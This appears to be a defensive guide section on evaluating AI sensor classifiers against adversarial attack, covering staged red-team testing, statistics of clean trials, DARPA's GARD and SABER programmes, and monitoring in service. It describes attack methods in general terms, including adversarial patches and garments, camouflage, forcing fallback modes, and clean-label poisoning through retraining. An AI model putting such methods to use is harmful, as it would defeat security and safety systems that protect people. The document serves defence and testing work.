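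The sensors would not be independent if they shared a power supply or data cable, because one cut would disable all three. The owner should give them separate supplies where possible and treat the loss of any sensor's signal as an alarm.

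## Testing before acceptance and responding in service

The depot's owner has chosen three sensors and a rule for combining them, and now has to decide whether to accept the system. Smaller tests can rule out explanations for a good result one at a time, whereas a single large demonstration would leave many explanations possible.

### A sequence of tests

| Stage | What the evaluator does | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
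|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Writes down the attacks, their limits and the pass mark before any results exist | A pass mark chosen to fit the results | Whether the statement describes the real adversary |
| 2. Clean performance | Measures misses and false alarms on the site's own equipment, with nobody interfering | A sensor that fails without an attack | Anything an adversary might do |
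| 3. Digital attack | Gives attackers the weights and every detail of the defences, and lets them edit the input | Defences that work only against someone who doesn't know about them | Whether the attack works outdoors |
| 4. Physical attack | Presents printed, worn or transmitted versions, with plain ones for comparison | Attacks that depend on setting exact input values | Other distances, angles and weather |
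| 5. Variation | Repeats stage 4 at other ranges and angles, in other weather, and with other units of the same sensor | Results that hold only in one spot | Attacks that nobody built |
| 6. Crude deception | Tries cover, noise, decoys and unusual approaches | The assumption that an adversary needs a computed attack | Cheap methods that nobody thought of |
| 7. Final decision | Counts alarms, patrols or weapon releases, without warning the guards | Classifier errors that never change the action | Behaviour after the next software update |

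Stage 3 comes before the field trials because it needs only computer time. If attackers with full knowledge fail digitally, a printed version of the same attack will probably fail too, and the evaluator can spend the field days on something else. A digital success is less conclusive, because the attack may still fail under physical conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that noise from recording and radio transmission was enough to stop their computed speech attack. An owner with only one day on site should do stages 2 and 6 first, since those results matter whatever the adversary knows.

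Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a similar sequence for research on surveillance cameras. Its five stages are digital tests, short-range physical tests, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. They observe that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. A supplier who cites published research will therefore usually have support for stages 3 and 4 but little for stage 7. Their last stage includes attacks that the wearer can switch on, so a tester should send the same garment past the camera with the attack off and with it on.

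The last stage has to include everything between the scene and the action. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a US military programme on attacking AI systems, makes this point in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He lists the environment, the sensors, the data links and the running model as separate places to attack, and says work so far has focused too much on the model.

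### How one trial yields several success rates

RAND's white-box result was a cut in accuracy from 73% to 8%. A supplier could truthfully describe this as a fall of 65 percentage points, an error rate of 92%, or a loss of 89% of the correct answers.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Suppose someone in a patterned coat walks past a camera 100 times. The camera misses the person in 90% of frames but still raises an alarm on 80 of the passes. The attack's success rate is 90% if testers count frames and 20% if they count passes.

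Differences in the threat model are harder to correct for, because no calculation can convert results under one threat model into results under another. The simulated underwater interferer had a higher success rate than the clothing that hid people from visible and thermal cameras, but the simulation assumed that the attacker knew the noise in advance, so the two rates do not show that underwater detectors are more fragile than cameras. Published rates may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some attacks they tried, and came to believe that some published results were cherry-picked.

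A fair comparison of two products gives the attackers the same knowledge, time and materials for each. The attackers should compute a new panel for each camera, because showing both cameras a panel computed for one supplier's network will make the other supplier's network look good. They can use the same blankets and netting for both.

### What 300 clean passes prove

If a sensor fails on a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

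- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 passes raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. At five minutes a pass, 300 passes take 25 hours of walking. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 passes, or 250 hours, so few owners will ever do it by trial.

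The formula applies only to independent trials, so 300 frames of one person walking past count as far fewer than 300 trials. Even 300 separate passes may not be independent. If testers make ten passes in each of 30 outfits and the outfit determines the result, they have in effect run 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those tried. Suppose an intruder can choose among ten disguises, and the testers try nine of them without a miss. If the tenth always works and the intruder finds it, the sensor will fail every time in service, even though the limit was correct for the other nine. Evaluators therefore need two kinds of test. Passes drawn at random from a stated range of conditions estimate a failure rate. A search by skilled attackers looks for the worst case. It produces either an example of a failure or a record that the attackers found none in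 a given number of days, and evaluators should not convert either result into a percentage.

A supplier may repair the classifier after a failure and restart the count of failure-free trials. That is reasonable if the new trials use objects that the supplier has not seen. If they reuse the old objects, a clean record may show only that the network has learned them.

### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on this problem. It set up the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios.

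The programme's public results are mainly tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a testbed called Armory, a software library of attacks and defences, a dataset for research on physical patches, and a set of practice defences for researchers to study. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers try a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and check that the results repeat. An evaluator can use it to start stage 3, but a defence that withstands known attacks still needs testing against an attack designed for it. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed GARD technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon therefore has the tools, but the transfer is not evidence that any sensor in service has passed a test with them.

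DARPA announced the second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. It started the programme because most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. The team may combine physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. The programme covers classifiers and similar models but not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

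Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out the plan to prospective bidders. Each of two nine-month exercises includes four experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its mission. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

- R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

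where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 km/h, so P is 0.4, with T at 0.5, C at 0.3 and equal weights. The weighted sum is 0.4 and R is 2.5. If the team then prepares the same attack faster and T falls to 0.3, R rises to 3.0.

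That 20% rise is the target for the third experiment, even though the vehicle is no slower than before. Readers of future SABER results should therefore look for P on its own. For drones, the slides also pair the mission success rate with the mission failure rate. Dividing the failure rate by the success rate would make a more damaging attack look less effective, so P presumably compares success rates with and without the attack.

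The programme is recent, and the exercises do not appear to have produced public results by October 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Buyers should not take this as support for a supplier's claim that the risk is small or a critic's claim that it is large.

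### A requirement and the means to meet it

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. It sets no numerical pass mark. It covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a surveillance camera like the depot's. Anyone citing the directive in a contract should check whether a later edition has replaced this one.

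According to Bastian's slides, the department still could not do such testing well two years after that edition. It reportedly had no red-team phases for AI security in its operational testing, no testing ground where a team could combine physical and digital attacks, and no proper guidelines for certifying or accrediting AI red teams. Bastian was arguing for a programme to fill these gaps, so he had a reason to present them as large. Even so, a supplier's statement that a weapon complies with the directive is weak evidence that it resists computed attacks unless the supplier can name the team that made the attacks and show what it tried.

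The slides contrast this with cybersecurity, where the department's testers first look for weaknesses with the developer's cooperation and then attack without it. A buyer can use the same order. The cooperative round finds the most faults per day because the testers have the model's weights. The second round shows how many of those faults an outsider could exploit.

### Why detection can take longest

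Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices and the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. They divide the response to an attack on an AI system into three steps. The time needed to detect the attack varies widely with luck, the frequency of spot checks, and statistical alerts. Deciding on a remedy takes days to weeks. Deploying it takes hours for a software update and weeks for training people.

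Staff discover false alarms when they investigate the alerts, and these supply examples for retraining. A missed target leaves no alert to investigate, so misses can go unnoticed for months. At the depot, a guard who watches the live view for one 20-minute block in an eight-hour shift will overlap with an intruder's four minutes on the track about 5% of the time (24 minutes out of 480). Even if the guard never overlooks anyone on the screen, an intruder who comes once a week would go unseen for 20 weeks on average.

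Splitting the same 20 minutes into ten two-minute looks raises the chance to 12.5%, because each look catches anyone present during a six-minute window. The average wait falls to eight weeks with no extra work. Other sensors can shorten it further. If the buried sensor reports footsteps and the camera reports nothing, someone should review the recording the same day.

Several other signs are worth logging:

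- one camera's detections drop while its neighbours' stay level;
- tracks repeatedly end at the same place;
- an object's label keeps changing while its path stays smooth;
- the same unexplained false alarm recurs at similar times, which may mean that someone is timing the patrol.

All of these have innocent causes too, such as a dirty lens or a new bus timetable. The owner can also send staff past the sensors in known disguises at unannounced times to measure the miss rate in service and give the guards practice.

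### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution alarm compares each input with the training data and warns when they differ too much. It suits cases like the striped trucks but is less suited to faint computed changes, because the altered picture may differ very little from ordinary ones. The alarm is also a model, and an adversary who knows about it can account for it when computing the change, as attackers have done with input filters.

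Many alarms check only the objects that a detector has found, so they miss any object that an attack has hidden from the detector. An alarm that checks the whole frame avoids this problem, but a person 15 pixels tall hardly changes the frame.

When attacks are rare, most warnings are false. If the depot camera produces 400 detections a day and the alarm wrongly flags 5% of them, it gives 140 false warnings a week. If one intruder comes each week and the alarm flags nine in ten intruders, only about one warning in 160 is genuine. The owner might therefore do better to watch the daily number of warnings than to rely on individual ones. A rise from 20 a day to 60 means that something has changed, though the cause may be snow rather than an attack.

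### Human review and fallback

In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, people review positive detections before anyone acts on them. These reviewers can stop a false alarm, but they never see a target that the software missed. The system's owner can correct this with little extra work by also sending them a few randomly chosen images in which the software found nothing.

An adversary can also use up the reviewers' time by causing false alarms. A guard who needs 20 seconds to check a picture carefully can handle three a minute. If four false alarms arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 seconds every minute, and after half an hour the newest picture waits ten minutes, which is as long as the patrol needs to reach the fence. An operator who supervises several drones has the same problem on a shorter timescale. The buyer should therefore time the operators under a realistic load.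 If a decision needs eight seconds and the engagement allows five, the operator has to approve or reject it before finishing the review.

The system needs a safer fallback for when the classifier looks unreliable. At the depot, the software could stop treating the absence of a camera alert as evidence that the area is clear, rely on the beam and the buried sensor, and request an extra patrol. An air-defence crew could go back to identifying targets by radar track and radio contact, and engage fewer of them, while a seeker may only be able to abort.

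An adversary who learns how to trigger the fallback can attack the system by doing so. If the depot's software switched the camera off whenever it detected an unfamiliar pattern, an intruder would only need to carry such a pattern to disable the camera. During stage 7, the evaluator should put the system into fallback and repeat some of the passes, because an adversary may prefer to attack it in that state.

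### How long new camouflage lasts

Zhang and colleagues consider it often trivial to retrain a model against a specific deception once defenders have found it. Todd Humphreys expects any one pattern on the striped trucks to lose its advantage, but he told RFE/RL that the classifier would first need retraining on thousands of images. Both views are expert judgements, and neither is accompanied by a measurement of how long a deception keeps working. A spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 initiative said that it was continuously adapting to new camouflage but gave no details.

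Collecting the images could take much longer than training on them. If a classifier needs 3,000 images and the defender's drones collect 50 usable ones a day, that takes 60 days, while a crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon. The defender can save time by painting stripes on one of its own trucks and filming it, or by adding stripes to existing pictures with software. Artificial examples worked for RAND's radar detector, at least against the same kind of reflector. The other side has to repaint a whole fleet, while one software update can reach every drone. Training on many invented patterns might also protect against the next design, though protection against one pattern has often failed to extend to another.

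The claim that camouflage works only briefly is most plausible for the kinds people notice. Photographs of the striped trucks, for example, appeared within days. But a grey blanket that nobody notices on the recording could keep working for years.

Retraining on the sensor's own recordings also makes clean-label poisoning possible. Someone who wants military trucks to pass as civilian could put the same paint on farm vehicles and let the defender collect and correctly label hundreds of them. The classifier might then associate the paint with harmless traffic. The defender can make this harder by limiting the share of new images from any one place or week, having a second person check the labels, and keeping a test set of staged passes that outsiders cannot influence.

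Every retraining produces a different classifier, so the earlier 300 clean passes are no longer evidence of how it performs. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), treats validating new weights, releasing them and activating them on a machine as separate steps. RAND's figure of hours for a software update covers deployment, and another 300 passes at the depot would add three working days. In an emergency, the owner could replay all the recorded attacks, including old ones that the network may no longer handle, and make 59 new passes in about five hours. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5%, which may be good enough to run the new version beside the old one until the full trial is complete. The old version should remain available, with a named person who can restore it.
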